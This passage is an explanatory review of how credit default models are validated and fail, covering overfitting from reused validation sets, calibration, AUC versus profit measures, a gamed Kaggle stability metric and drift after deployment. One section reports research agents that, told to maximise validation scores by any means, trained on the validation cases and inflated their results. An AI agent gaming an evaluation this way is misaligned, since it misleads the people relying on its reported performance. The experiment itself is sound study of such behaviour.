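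The fresh agents reproduced 38 of the 41 record-setting models, meaning their validation results were no more than 5% worse. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Agents without a summary did only about as well as the original agent in its first round, so the summaries carried useful information.

The 5% tolerance is wide enough that the test could miss overfitting of the size that Schröder and colleagues measured. If the original model had an accuracy of 80%, a reproduction would pass with 76%. The formal guarantee is even looser. With 5,000 validation cases and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary is about 20 percentage points.

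Separate test data provide stronger evidence. The original agents' validation and test scores stayed close on all eight datasets. The scores also stayed close when the agents were told only whether each model had beaten the previous best, with gaps of at most 1.9 percentage points on the five classification tasks. Bertran and colleagues suggest that this coarse feedback was enough because the agents often chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect without exact scores.

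The researchers also made the agents overfit by giving them the labelled validation cases and telling them to maximise validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 recorded improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the test result. This gap disappeared when fresh agents tried to reproduce the models from 128-token summaries.

Besides the change of instructions, the validation sets were smaller than in the main experiment on five of the eight datasets. The CIFAR-10 set shrank from 5,000 cases to 200, and a tenth of its labels were deliberately wrong. On every dataset, the agents found that they could train directly on the validation cases. The result is a clear warning about giving agents access to validation data, but it does not measure the harm from repeatedly seeing scores.

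### Gaps that remain under controlled conditions

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents under the same conditions, all using the same language model. Each agent had 100 steps to improve an existing method on each of 18 machine learning tasks, and the researchers ran every search three times, for 324 runs in total. The agents saw only validation results. At the end of each run, the benchmark's software used a separate test set to score the version with the best validation result.

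To compare tasks with different metrics, Zou and colleagues divided each improvement by the metric's full range, so 0.03 on a task scored by accuracy means three percentage points. The gap is the absolute difference between the improvements on validation and test data.

| Agent | Average test improvement | Average validation–test gap |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 |
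| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The average gap ranged from about an eighth of the average improvement for The AI Scientist v2 to about three-tenths for AIRA and OpenEvolve. So most of the improvement carried over to new data, but the validation scores could be quite inaccurate. Across all the runs, gap size was not significantly related to final performance.

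An absolute difference doesn't show which score was higher, so we can't assume that the validation score overstated performance in every case. Some of the tasks also test performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, where validation and test results may differ for reasons unrelated to reuse. Autoresearch, which follows the validation score most literally by keeping a change only if the score improves, had a gap in the middle of the range.

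### Does a lender with few defaults resemble the reassuring cases?

The number of models tried explains little of the difference between these results. Tens of thousands of Kaggle submissions caused little overfitting, while 250 tries inflated the winner's accuracy by about three points in the experiments with small validation sets. The studies that found little overfitting had consistent scoring, and most had large validation sets and candidates that differed in quality. On Kaggle and in the controlled agent experiments, the people or agents searching could not see the validation labels. Researchers could see the labels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so hiding them is not always necessary. The worst results came from small samples, unreliable scoring or training on the validation data.

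The lender meets some of these conditions. It scores every candidate on the same 5,000 loans and can use one program to do so. But its analysts may well have access to the loan records. If they look up the defaulters that a model ranked as safe and design a variable to catch them, they are using much more than a score, and retraining on those loans would be even worse.

The lender's biggest problem is noise. Its AUC has a standard error of about 0.018, the same as an accuracy of 75% measured on about 570 cases. By this rough comparison, the lender's 5,000 loans are much closer to the 500 validation cases in the study by Schröder and colleagues than to the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. To measure AUC as precisely as an accuracy of 75% on 10,000 cases, the lender would need about 4,400 defaulters, or 88,000 loans at its current default rate.

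Similarity between candidates would reduce the inflation, but perhaps by less than in the earlier examples, which assumed a correlation of 0.9 between the candidates' errors. If the correlation were 0.6, as it was for the image models, the highest validation AUC among 100 equally good candidates would be about 0.029 too high on average, instead of 0.014.

The lender can still trust large differences. Replacing a logistic regression with boosted trees raised AUC by 0.065 on the Taiwanese credit card data, and an improvement of that size would probably hold on new loans from the same population. But the lender has little reason, based on the studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, to trust the differences of 0.005 or less that separate candidates late in the tuning.

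## What does a lender's headline metric leave out?

With an unlimited number of past loans instead of 5,000, the lender could measure every candidate model's AUC exactly and eliminate the winner's curse, but it could still choose the wrong model. AUC measures only how well a model ranks defaulters against repayers, while the lender also needs to know how many borrowers will default, how much money it will lose and whom to approve. The loans would also all come from applicants the lender had approved.

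### Predicted default rates

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted default rates match the actual ones, so that about 5% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 5% default. Halving every prediction would ruin the calibration but leave AUC unchanged. A lender that made 10,000 loans using the halved predictions might expect 250 defaults and get 500. If it also set interest rates from them, it would charge too little on every loan.

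This omission is fairly easy to repair. Hand notes that a simple transformation can turn any numerical score into a probability estimate. For example, the lender can fit a logistic regression that predicts default from the score alone. The transformation keeps the borrowers in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But the lender has to know that the transformation is needed, and can't tell that from a high AUC.

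Tuning on ranking alone can leave calibration very poor, as shown by a recent benchmark of *survival models*, which predict how long it will be until an event such as a death or a default. Researchers usually compare these models by the concordance index, which is related to AUC and measures how often a model assigns the higher risk to the person whose event comes first. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on 49 datasets, most of them from outside finance. They tuned each method separately for three validation metrics, including the concordance index and the integrated Brier score. The latter is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, taken over time. Lower scores are better, and poor calibration raises them.

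The table shows the estimated effect on test data of choosing settings by Brier score instead of concordance.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in concordance | Calibration error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | −0.083 | +0.001 | 0.08 |
| SurvTRACE (neural network) | −0.068 | +0.002 | 0.14 |
| DeepHit (neural network) | −0.032 | −0.001 | 0.47 |
| Random survival forest | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.96 |
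| CoxNet (penalised regression) | −0.002 | −0.009 | 0.85 |

For the three flexible methods at the top, calibration improved greatly and ranking hardly changed. Many settings of these methods seem to rank people about equally well but differ widely in calibration, so a search based only on ranking selects among them more or less arbitrarily. The forest and the regression had little to gain. A lender that tunes boosted trees for AUC has more reason to worry about poor calibration than one that uses a traditional regression, though recalibrating the chosen model afterwards might recover much of the loss.

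### A higher AUC and a lower profit

Recalibration can't help if the model puts borrowers in the wrong order near the approval cutoff. Suppose two models each sort the same 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would default, into three bands.

| Band | Defaulters, model A | Defaulters, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 200 | 50 | 60 |
| Middle 400 | 48 | 20 |
| Safest 400 | 2 | 20 |

All borrowers in a band have the same score, and ties count as half. Under model A, each of the 50 defaulters in the riskiest band outranks the 750 repayers in the safer bands and ties with the 150 in its own, which gives 50 × (750 + 75) = 41,250 pairs. The middle band adds 48 × 574 = 27,552 and the safest band 2 × 199 = 398. The total is 69,200 of the 90,000 pairs, an AUC of 0.769. The same calculation for model B gives 0.722.

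Now suppose the lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default. Lending to a band is profitable if its default rate is below one in seven, or about 14.3%. The riskiest band has a default rate of 25% under model A and 30% under model B, and no other band is above 12%. With either model, the lender earns the most by rejecting the riskiest 200 applicants and approving the other 800.

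profit with A = 750 × $100 − 50 × $600 = $45,000

profit with B = 760 × $100 − 40 × $600 = $52,000

Model B has the lower AUC and earns $7,000 more. Model A's strength is in separating the middle band from the safest one, but the lender approves both, so this adds to the AUC and not to the profit. (It would be worth something to a lender that charged riskier borrowers a higher rate.)

Profit also depends on the size of each loss. If the 40 defaulters that model B approves had larger loans and cost the lender $900 each, model B's profit would drop to $40,000, below model A's, but neither model's AUC would change.

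### Hand's objection to AUC

The statistician David Hand argues in *How to evaluate credit scorecards* (2009) that comparing two models by Gini or AUC amounts to judging them by different costs.

Approving a defaulter costs the lender $600, and rejecting a repayer costs it $100 in lost income. Because the ratio of these costs is 6 to 1, the lender should stop lending at a default risk of one in seven. Conversely, a lender that stops at a default risk of p is behaving as if the ratio were (1 − p)/p, so stopping at 5% implies a ratio of 19 to 1.

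Suppose the lender has no idea what the ratio is and decides to average over many possible ratios. It picks an applicant at random, uses the ratio at which lending to that applicant would just break even, and works out its loss from wrong decisions. It then repeats this for every applicant. If the two costs are scaled to add up to 1, the average loss per applicant is

average loss = share of defaulters × share of repayers × (1 − Gini)

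So ranking models by Gini is the same as ranking them by this average loss, but the ratios in the average depend on the model. Model A puts 400 of the 1,000 applicants in a band with a default rate of 0.5%, so two-fifths of its average comes from a ratio of 199 to 1. Model B puts 800 applicants in bands with a rate of 5%, so its average never includes a ratio above 19 to 1. The lender's true ratio is 6 to 1 whichever model it uses. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in millimetres and another's in feet, then calling the person with the larger number taller. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) states that the cost ratio is a property of the problem and must be the same for every classifier applied to it.

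The KS statistic avoids this inconsistency but arbitrarily fixes the ratio at the number of repayers per defaulter, which is 9 in this example and 19 in the lender's validation set.

Hand's alternative, the *H measure*, averages the loss over the same set of cost ratios for every model. His standard version weights each value of c in proportion to c(1 − c), where c is the cost of one type of error as a share of the two errors' combined cost. In an example with 6,378 cases, two models predicted who would settle a debt immediately. The first had the higher Gini, at 0.580 against 0.500, but the H measure ranked the second higher, at 0.027 against 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

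The standard weights treat cost ratios of 6 to 1 and 1 to 6 as equally plausible, which describes lending poorly. Hand recommends also calculating a version with weights that reflect the user's beliefs about the costs.

### Expected maximum profit

A lender can also put its finances directly into the metric. Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues (2014), in *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures*, propose a measure called *expected maximum profit*, or EMP. It begins with the gain from using a model compared with approving everybody, as a fraction of the amount lent:

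gain = λ × (share of applicants who are rejected defaulters) − ROI × (share of applicants who are rejected repayers)

Here λ is the fraction of a loan that the lender loses when the borrower defaults, and ROI is the lender's return on a repaid loan. If every loan in the example is for $1,000, then λ is 0.6 and ROI is 0.1. Model A's gain is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, and model B's is 0.6 × 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.022. On $1 million of loans, the difference between the two models is $7,000, the same as before.

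λ varies because some defaulters eventually repay everything and others nothing. EMP is therefore the gain from the best cutoff at each value of λ, averaged over the distribution of λ. The calculation also gives the share of applicants the lender should reject, which AUC does not.

Verbraken and colleagues drew four artificial ROC curves with the same AUC, 0.65, and calculated the expected maximum profit (EMP) for each in a population with a 20% default rate. The gain ranged from 0.76% to 1.65% of the amount lent, so models with identical AUCs can differ in value by a factor of two.

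Their evidence from real loans is less clear. They used two datasets of small-business loans from a government lender, one of 37,492 loans to new borrowers and one of 103,466 to returning borrowers. For each metric, they tuned a neural network on validation data and set a cutoff, then measured profit on a test set. They also fitted logistic regressions, which had no settings to tune.

| Borrowers and model | Profit using AUC (euros) | Profit using EMP (euros) | Difference |
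|---|---|---|---|
| New, neural network | 719,754 | 764,680 | 6.2% |
| Returning, neural network | 3,662,233 | 3,781,266 | 3.3% |
| New, logistic regression | 691,468 | 691,485 | 0.0% |
| Returning, logistic regression | 3,528,172 | 3,687,437 | 4.5% |

EMP gave better results in every comparison, mostly because of the cutoff rather than the choice of model. For new borrowers, AUC and EMP led to the same network settings, so the 6.2% gain comes from the cutoff. The regressions also differ only in their cutoffs. EMP led to a different model in only one of the four cases, and that result combines the effects of the model and the cutoff. The study is better evidence for using profit to decide whom to approve than for using it to choose between models.

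EMP also needs inputs that the lender may get wrong. When Verbraken and colleagues replaced the observed distribution of losses with a standard theoretical one, profit fell by about 10% in one case. The measure assumes that λ has the same distribution at every score, so it would not capture a tendency for the riskiest-looking defaulters to cause larger losses.

### When costs and cutoffs are unknown

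The usual defence of AUC is that the lender does not know its future costs when it chooses a model. Hand's earlier paper on scorecard assessment accepts this difficulty and describes the Gini as one way to deal with it.

Suppose a recession raises the loss on a default from $600 to $1,500. A lender using model A would then earn the most by approving only the safest 400 applicants, for a profit of 398 × $100 − 2 × $1,500 = $36,800. Model B has no band that safe, so a lender using it would still approve 800 applicants and earn $16,000. A lender that chose model B for its higher profit at $600 would have the less profitable model whenever a default costs more than about $950.

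AUC ranked model A higher from the start, but this was partly luck, because AUC doesn't account for how likely such a recession is. Model B is the better choice for a lender that expects losses between $500 and $900. Hand suggests a compromise for lenders with only a rough idea of where the cutoff will be. They name the lowest, most likely and highest values they can imagine, then average the cost over that range, with most weight near the most likely value.

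*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports that other proponents of ROC analysis consider Hand's assumptions unnatural and have shown that AUC is consistent under slightly different ones that do not require guessing the costs.

 *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* itself calls Hand's distributional assumptions arbitrary, though it also thinks AUC is of limited value for evaluating classifiers.

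AUC has an interpretation that treats every model alike. It is the average share of defaulters a lender would reject if the percentage of repayers it rejected were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Hand acknowledges this interpretation, but replies that a lender can choose how many people to reject, whereas the costs of its mistakes are a fact about its business. He also shows that no measure can hold both rejection rates and costs fixed across models, because using the same range of rejection rates for two models generally means using different ranges of costs, and vice versa.

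The disagreement is therefore about what would stay the same if the lender switched models. A lender that can fund exactly 800 loans will approve 800 people under either model, so it can reasonably compare models at a fixed approval rate. A lender that is free to approve anyone profitable should hold the costs fixed. A lender that knows either its approval rate or its costs can use a better metric than AUC, which also averages over approval rates that the lender would never use.

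### Working out the Gini that a business plan needs

Lenders are unlikely to abandon the Gini soon, and Tran and Nguyen suggest a way to keep it while accounting for the economics. They start from a business aim and calculate the lowest Gini that would let a lender meet it.

Suppose a lender wants to approve 75% of applicants, with no more than 4% of the approved borrowers defaulting, and 10% of all applicants would default. Out of 1,000 applicants, it must approve 750 people, including at most 30 of the 100 defaulters. It must therefore approve 720 of the 900 repayers. The model has to let through 80% of repayers but only 30% of defaulters. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, must be at least

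d = Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.30) = 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.366

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This distance converts into a Gini:

required Gini = 2Φ(d/√2) − 1 = 0.666

Tran and Nguyen built a scorecard on the German Credit file that had a Gini of 0.602 on 300 test loans, which falls short of this aim. They also considered a profit aim of 700 per applicant, where a repaid loan earns 1,500 and a default loses 9,000. This profit aim requires a Gini of only 0.536, which the scorecard exceeds.

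Allowing for sampling error, they estimate a 15% chance that the scorecard truly meets the requirement for the first aim and an 86% chance for the second, the profit aim. The 86% looks too high, because the reported split happened to give a higher Gini than the scorecard's average of 0.555 over 50 random splits of the data. With a measured Gini of 0.555 on a test set of the same size, the chance of meeting the profit aim would be about 62%.

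The required Gini also depends heavily on the default rate among applicants. For the approval aim, it is zero at a default rate of 4%, 0.563 at 8% and 0.899 at 20%. The assumed shape of the score distributions matters less for the approval aim, where nine shapes gave requirements between 0.650 and 0.675, than for the profit aim, where they gave requirements between 0.415 and 0.560. As with models A and B, profit depends on how well a model ranks people near one cutoff, and models with the same Gini can differ a good deal there.

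### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender only learns whether someone repays if it gives them a loan, so its validation set contains only people who passed its earlier approval rules.

Suppose the lender has always rejected applicants with a recent bankruptcy. None of its validation loans went to these applicants, so a model that ignores bankruptcy can score as well as one that treats it as a serious warning. If the lender picks the model that ignores bankruptcy and drops the old rule, it will begin lending to people with recent bankruptcies without any evidence of how well they repay.

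Tran and Nguyen point out that this kind of selection can raise or lower the measured Gini. The distortion comes from changes in which defaulters and repayers are in the sample. A change in the proportion of defaulters does not distort the Gini by itself, because the Gini compares defaulters with repayers regardless of how many there are of each.

An example from Hand shows both directions. In it, 10% of applicants would default, higher scores mean lower risk, and the lender approves everyone who scores above zero. Repayers' and defaulters' scores are both normally distributed. Repayers' scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 with both scorecards. Defaulters' scores have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 with the first scorecard, and a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 with the second. Hand gives the Gini and the default rate among approved applicants,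 and the Gini for all applicants can be calculated from the same distributions.

| | First scorecard | Second scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Gini among approved applicants | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Gini among all applicants | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 4.7% | 5.2% |

The second scorecard has almost twice the Gini of the first when measured only on approved applicants, yet it approves more defaulters. Its approved defaulters cluster just above the cutoff, so they rank below most of the approved repayers. This ordering raises the Gini even though all of these people get a loan.

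Hand uses the example to argue that lenders should judge a scorecard by the default rate among the people it approves. But the example also gives a reason not to measure the Gini on approved applicants only. A lender that could see every applicant's outcome would find that the first scorecard has the higher Gini as well as the lower default rate.

Hand's preferred measure, the default rate among approved applicants, has the same limitation when a lender is choosing a new model. The lender can easily observe this rate for a scorecard already in use. But a new scorecard would approve some people whom the old one turned down, and nobody knows how many of them would have defaulted. Lenders can use statistical methods called *reject inference* to estimate the missing outcomes, but these methods depend on assumptions about rejected applicants that data on approved loans cannot confirm.

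### Home Credit's stability contest

When a metric leaves something out, an obvious response is to add it. The consumer lender Home Credit tried this in a Kaggle competition in 2024. It wanted a default model that would stay accurate over time, so its metric included a penalty for models that got worse. The scoring program calculated a Gini for each week of test loans and fitted a straight line through the weekly values. It then calculated

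score = average weekly Gini + 88 × min(0, slope) − 0.5 × standard deviation of the residuals

The middle term is negative if the line is falling and zero otherwise. The residuals are the gaps between the weekly values and the line, so the last term penalises erratic performance.

Suppose a model's Gini falls steadily from 0.69 to 0.59 over 101 weeks. The slope is −0.001 per week, which lowers the model's score by 0.088. An entrant could avoid this penalty by deliberately making the early predictions worse, for example by adding random noise to them.

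| Weekly Gini | Average | Slope penalty | Residual penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.69 to 0.59 | 0.6400 | 0.0880 | 0 | 0.5520 |
| Spoiled to a flat 0.59 | 0.5900 | 0 | 0 | 0.5900 |
| Spoiled in the first half only, so that it rises from 0.59 to 0.64 and falls back to 0.59 | 0.6148 | 0 | 0.0073 | 0.6075 |

Both spoiled versions score higher than the original, though neither is better in any week. Lowering the first week's Gini by 0.01 reduces the average by about 0.0001 but adds about 0.0005 to the score through the slope. The spoiled model is no more stable than the original. Its underlying accuracy is still falling in the last week and would presumably keep falling after the test.

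Entrants noticed this early in the competition. *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论* (Coggle数据科学, 2024), a Chinese article that relays discussions from Kaggle's forum, describes how someone could make a model perform worse in the first half of the test period and better in the second. Weights & Biases' *Creating a predictive models to assess the risk of mortgage clients*, an entrant's account, reports that participants did exploit the slope term by adjusting their predictions on the test cases to cancel it.

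According to Coggle数据科学, the organisers announced that they would make the test data more like real use, where a model can see only past predictions and performance. They expected this to take two weeks, planned to extend the competition, and warned that they probably could not rescore old submissions. They also invited proposals for a new metric but did not promise to adopt one.

One proposal was to score each model by its average weekly Gini minus 0.9 times the standard deviation. The declining model would then score about 0.614 and the flat one 0.590, so flattening the whole series would no longer raise the score. An entrant could still gain about 0.0005 by deliberately worsening predictions for only the earliest weeks, far less than the 0.055 available under the original metric. However, the formula penalises a model that improves over time as heavily as one that declines.

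Home Credit seems to have kept its original formula after the dispute. *Predicting Loan Default* (Ali Medina and Kong, 2024), a team's slides dated 26 April, still uses it two months later, and *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) calls it the competition's official metric. Neither source shows whether the planned changes to the test data stopped the exploit. If entrants could still tell early weeks from late ones, the formula would have kept rewarding them for making their predictions for the early weeks worse.

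## Why do loan models fail after deployment?

Home Credit tried to reward stability because a default model can lose accuracy once a lender starts using it. Borrowers may change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession or a competitor's advertising, which is called *population drift*. People may also change their behaviour because the lender now uses the model to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Unlike population drift, this change would not have happened if the lender had built the model but never used it.

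### A lead that fades before launch

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argues that drift can wipe out the small advantages that sophisticated models show in testing. His main example uses data from a large British bank, which made 92,258 unsecured personal loans between January 1993 and November 1997. Each loan had a 24-month term, and about 9% went bad.

Hand fitted two models to every second borrower among the first 5,000. One was a linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted facts about the borrower, much as a logistic regression does. The other was a decision tree, which can pick up more complicated patterns. He then applied both models, unchanged, to other borrowers up to the 60,000th.

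The tree did better at first, and its lead only began to fade at around the 40,000th borrower. That looks like a long useful life, but the bank could not have used either model at the start. It would have had to wait two years after the 5,000th loan to know which of those borrowers had repaid. The bank was making about 1,560 loans a month, so by then it would have been considering roughly its 40,000th borrower. The tree would have gone into service just as its advantage was running out. (Hand notes that survival models can make use of loans that are still running, which would shorten the wait.)

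His explanation is that simple models capture the largest differences between defaulters and repayers, and refinements capture smaller ones. When the population shifts, the large differences are more likely to persist. If so, a lead of 0.005 in AUC might be real on the lender's 5,000 old loans and still give no advantage on next year's applicants.

### The replies to Hand

Ross Gayler, who worked in credit scoring, was one of four commentators who replied in the same journal issue, and he agreed with Hand. In *Comment*, Gayler (2006) writes that the oldest data behind a credit model are commonly three years old when the lender starts using it, and that the model then often runs for another three years. Practitioners therefore prefer the effects of single variables to interactions found by automated search, because they believe the single effects are more stable. As a compromise, Gayler suggests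 fitting a linear model first and then fitting a tree to whatever the linear model leaves unexplained. If the tree's patterns fade, the linear part still accounts for most of the prediction.

The statistician Jerome Friedman was less convinced. Hand had compared linear discriminant analysis with the best published result on ten standard datasets, and found that it achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common class. Friedman's *Comment* (2006) points out that on more than half of these datasets the linear method also made at least 45% more errors than the best method. Both descriptions are correct. On the Vehicle dataset, always guessing the most common class is wrong 75% of the time, the linear method 21.6% and the best method 14.5%. The linear method therefore achieves 88% of the possible improvement, but makes about 50% more errors than the best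 method.

Friedman's more important objection concerns drift itself. The usual protection against drift is *regularisation*, which means limiting how closely a model fits its training data. Most modern methods have a setting for this, so an analyst can make boosted trees as simple as they like. Older methods regularise by a fixed amount, and Friedman sees no reason to think that amount is the right one.

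Analysts normally choose how strongly to regularise a model by its validation score, and Friedman warns that under drift they will regularise too little. The validation loans come from the same period as the training loans, so models score better for fitting details of that period that will not last. Drift therefore lowers the chosen model's performance and also gives the wrong candidates better validation scores, even if the validation set is large enough to remove all sampling noise.

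In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) accepts much of this and softens his claim, saying that newer methods are a real advance but that people have exaggerated their practical effect. He advises analysts who expect drift to model it or regularise more heavily. If they have no idea how much more to regularise, he sees no reason to expect the modern method to beat the old one.

A change in the default rate alone is easier to handle than some other changes, because it leaves the AUC the same, though the lender has to recalibrate the model's predictions. *Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) describes *cost curves*, which plot a model's expected cost for every combination of default rate and error costs, so that a lender can see when one model is better than another. Holte concedes that cost curves do not help when the characteristics of defaulters change.

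Stine (2006) complains in *Comment* that Hand offers too few real applications where complex models failed. The criticism seems fair, because the evidence that the complex model's lead over the simpler one faded comes from one bank and one pair of models, and drift in 1990s Britain may have been unusually fast or slow.

### Small margins that survived at a Danish bank

Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*. They built three default models for the Danish lender Nykredit using data on 129,789 borrowers observed between August 2017 and December 2019. The first was an ordinary logistic regression on monthly summaries of each borrower's accounts, and the second was XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, on the same summaries. The third was a "functional" logistic regression that used the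 whole path of daily balances. The researchers used AUC on a validation set of 31,352 borrowers to choose the variables for the two regressions and the settings for XGBoost.

They then froze all three models and scored 177,338 borrowers from 2021 to 2024.

| Model | AUC on test set, 2017–19 | AUC out of time, 2021–24 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional logistic regression | 0.8996 | 0.8901 | 0.0095 |
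| XGBoost | 0.8940 | 0.8852 | 0.0088 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.8902 | 0.8823 | 0.0079 |

Every model got worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The functional model's lead over the ordinary regression shrank from 0.0094 to 0.0078 and was statistically significant in both periods. XGBoost's lead over the ordinary regression shrank from 0.0038 to 0.0029. Under Hand's argument, leads this small should have disappeared.

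This bank might be an easy case. Its models score existing borrowers from their recent account behaviour, so new information keeps arriving, whereas Hand's models relied on what the lender knew when it made the loan. The Danish models predict default over one year, so analysts don't have to wait two years for outcomes. The later results also pool four years of data, which could hide a lead that was large in 2021 and gone by 2024. Still, the study shows that drift does not always erase a small advantage, so a lender can't assume either outcome in advance.

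### When using the model changes the borrowers

Stine borrows an example from Hand to show how a model can change the data it is later refitted on. A lender discovers that people who drive white cars are poor risks and stops lending to them. When it refits the model a few years later, none of its borrowers drives a white car, so the variable no longer predicts anything and the analysts drop it. The lender then starts lending to white-car drivers again and has to rediscover that they are poor risks.

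Stine also describes a model he helped build to predict which job applicants would succeed. During the two-year wait for outcomes, the economy and the applicants changed, which is ordinary drift. But the company also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions that the model found important, and Stine suspects that the new questions no longer measured the same things. The model disappointed, and it would be hard to say how much each change contributed.

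### US subprime mortgages

In the best-documented case in lending, lenders changed their behaviour because investors relied on a few recorded facts about each loan. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with a poor credit history) issued from 1997 to 2006. During that time, the share of new subprime loans that were *securitised*, or sold on to investors, grew from about 30% to almost 85%. The figures here come from the January 2009 draft.

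Investors could see what Rajan and colleagues call hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value). They could not see soft information, such as a loan officer's impression that the borrower was about to lose a job. A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to collect soft information, but one that sells them gets the same price with or without it.

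Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and the same loan-to-value ratio. Ninety of them have a 5% risk of default and ten have a 50% risk, and only an interview can tell the two groups apart. If the lender interviews everyone and rejects the ten, 5% of its borrowers default. If it stops interviewing and lends to all 100, 9.5% default. A model fitted to loans made when the lender interviewed everyone will still predict 5%, because the applicants' recorded scores and ratios haven't changed.

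Rajan and colleagues found that credit score and loan-to-value ratio together explained 3% of the variation in interest rates between loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same credit score also became more alike, and did so faster at low scores, where soft information should matter most. Both changes are what one would expect if lenders had stopped using other information.

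When a default model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 was used to predict which later loans would default within two years, it predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003 onwards, they were also larger for loans with little documentation of income or assets than for fully documented loans.

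A *placebo test* applies the same method where the suspected cause is absent. Rajan and colleagues ran one by using loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on poorly documented loans made in 1999, and loans from 1997–1999 to predict defaults on those made in 2000. Securitisation was still fairly low in those years, and the average error was close to zero. So using old mortgages to predict new ones does not by itself explain the later errors.

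### How much was due to house prices?

House prices, the obvious rival explanation, can't easily account for the errors for loans made in 2004 or before. Homeowners default more often when their home is worth less than they owe, but on a national index, prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007.

For the last two years of loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model on all the earlier years. They then added the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known at the time. The table gives the actual default rate minus the predicted one, in percentage points.

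| Year of loan | Model fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices account for much of the error that remained after refitting, but they leave 59% of it unexplained for 2005 and 40% for 2006. Rajan and colleagues summarise the unexplained share as about half.

That half could overstate the lenders' part. The refitted model learned the effect of house prices mostly from years when they rose, so it may have underestimated the effect of a fall. Securitisation was also rising across the market, and the data did not show how much each lender sold, so anything else that worsened steadily after 2000 could have contributed. The comparison by documentation is some evidence that lenders did play a part. Loans with full and with little documentation came largely from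 the same neighbourhoods and so faced much the same local economy, yet the model did worse on the loans where soft information mattered more.

Interest rates at each credit score became less varied, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that cheaper funding led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. Lending to riskier borrowers should have made those rates more varied.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in the published version of *The failure of models that predict failure*, put more weight on selection. They argue that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics suggested a higher risk. The pattern of errors is the same, and the model predicts too few defaults among borrowers for whom soft information is valuable.

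### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues present their results as an example of the *Lucas critique*, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. People adapt their behaviour to the rules, so a statistical relationship estimated under one set of rules may not hold under another. In the mortgage market, the relationship between credit score and default depended on how lenders screened borrowers, which in turn depended on whether the lender would keep the loan.

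Collecting more historical data, the usual remedy for a poor model, could make matters worse here because a longer history mixes loans made before and after lenders stopped screening carefully. Refitting on recent loans works better once enough of them have matured, but only until incentives change again. Rating agencies were slow to adjust. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the market had begun to collapse.

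The mortgage case is a little different from that of a lender whose model affects its own applicants. Nobody deployed the model that Rajan and colleagues fitted. Investors priced loans on a short list of variables, and the lenders selling to them changed their behaviour in response. A bank that buys loans from brokers, and accepts any loan whose recorded facts give a good enough score, gives those brokers the same incentive.

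### Borrowers who alter their details

Borrowers can also respond to a model by inflating their credit scores. Rajan and colleagues checked whether subprime borrowers had done this by looking for scores that dropped soon after the loan. These drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but manipulation could explain the model's errors only if it was concentrated among those with low scores. So manipulation was probably not the main cause of the errors in that market.

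In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, applicants can alter their details at a known cost. The simplest version has one variable and a quadratic cost, so doubling the alteration quadruples its cost.

Suppose a lender has learned from honest data that

chance of repayment = a + bx

where x is the applicant's average bank balance in thousands of dollars, a is 80% and b is 4 percentage points. An applicant can borrow from a relative to add m to the balance, which does nothing for his or her ability to repay. Let each extra point of predicted repayment be worth 1 unit to the applicant, and let the alteration cost (c/2)m² units. The applicant's net benefit is

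bm − (c/2)m²

This is largest when m = b/c, so the prediction ends up too high by b × b/c, or b²/c.

With c = 8, every applicant adds $500 to their balance and gains 2 points. If the average true balance is $3,000, the lender expects 6% of applicants to default, but 8% do. Because everyone's balance rises by the same amount, the applicants stay in the same order and the AUC and Gini don't change, so a lender that monitors only its Gini wouldn't notice the extra defaults.

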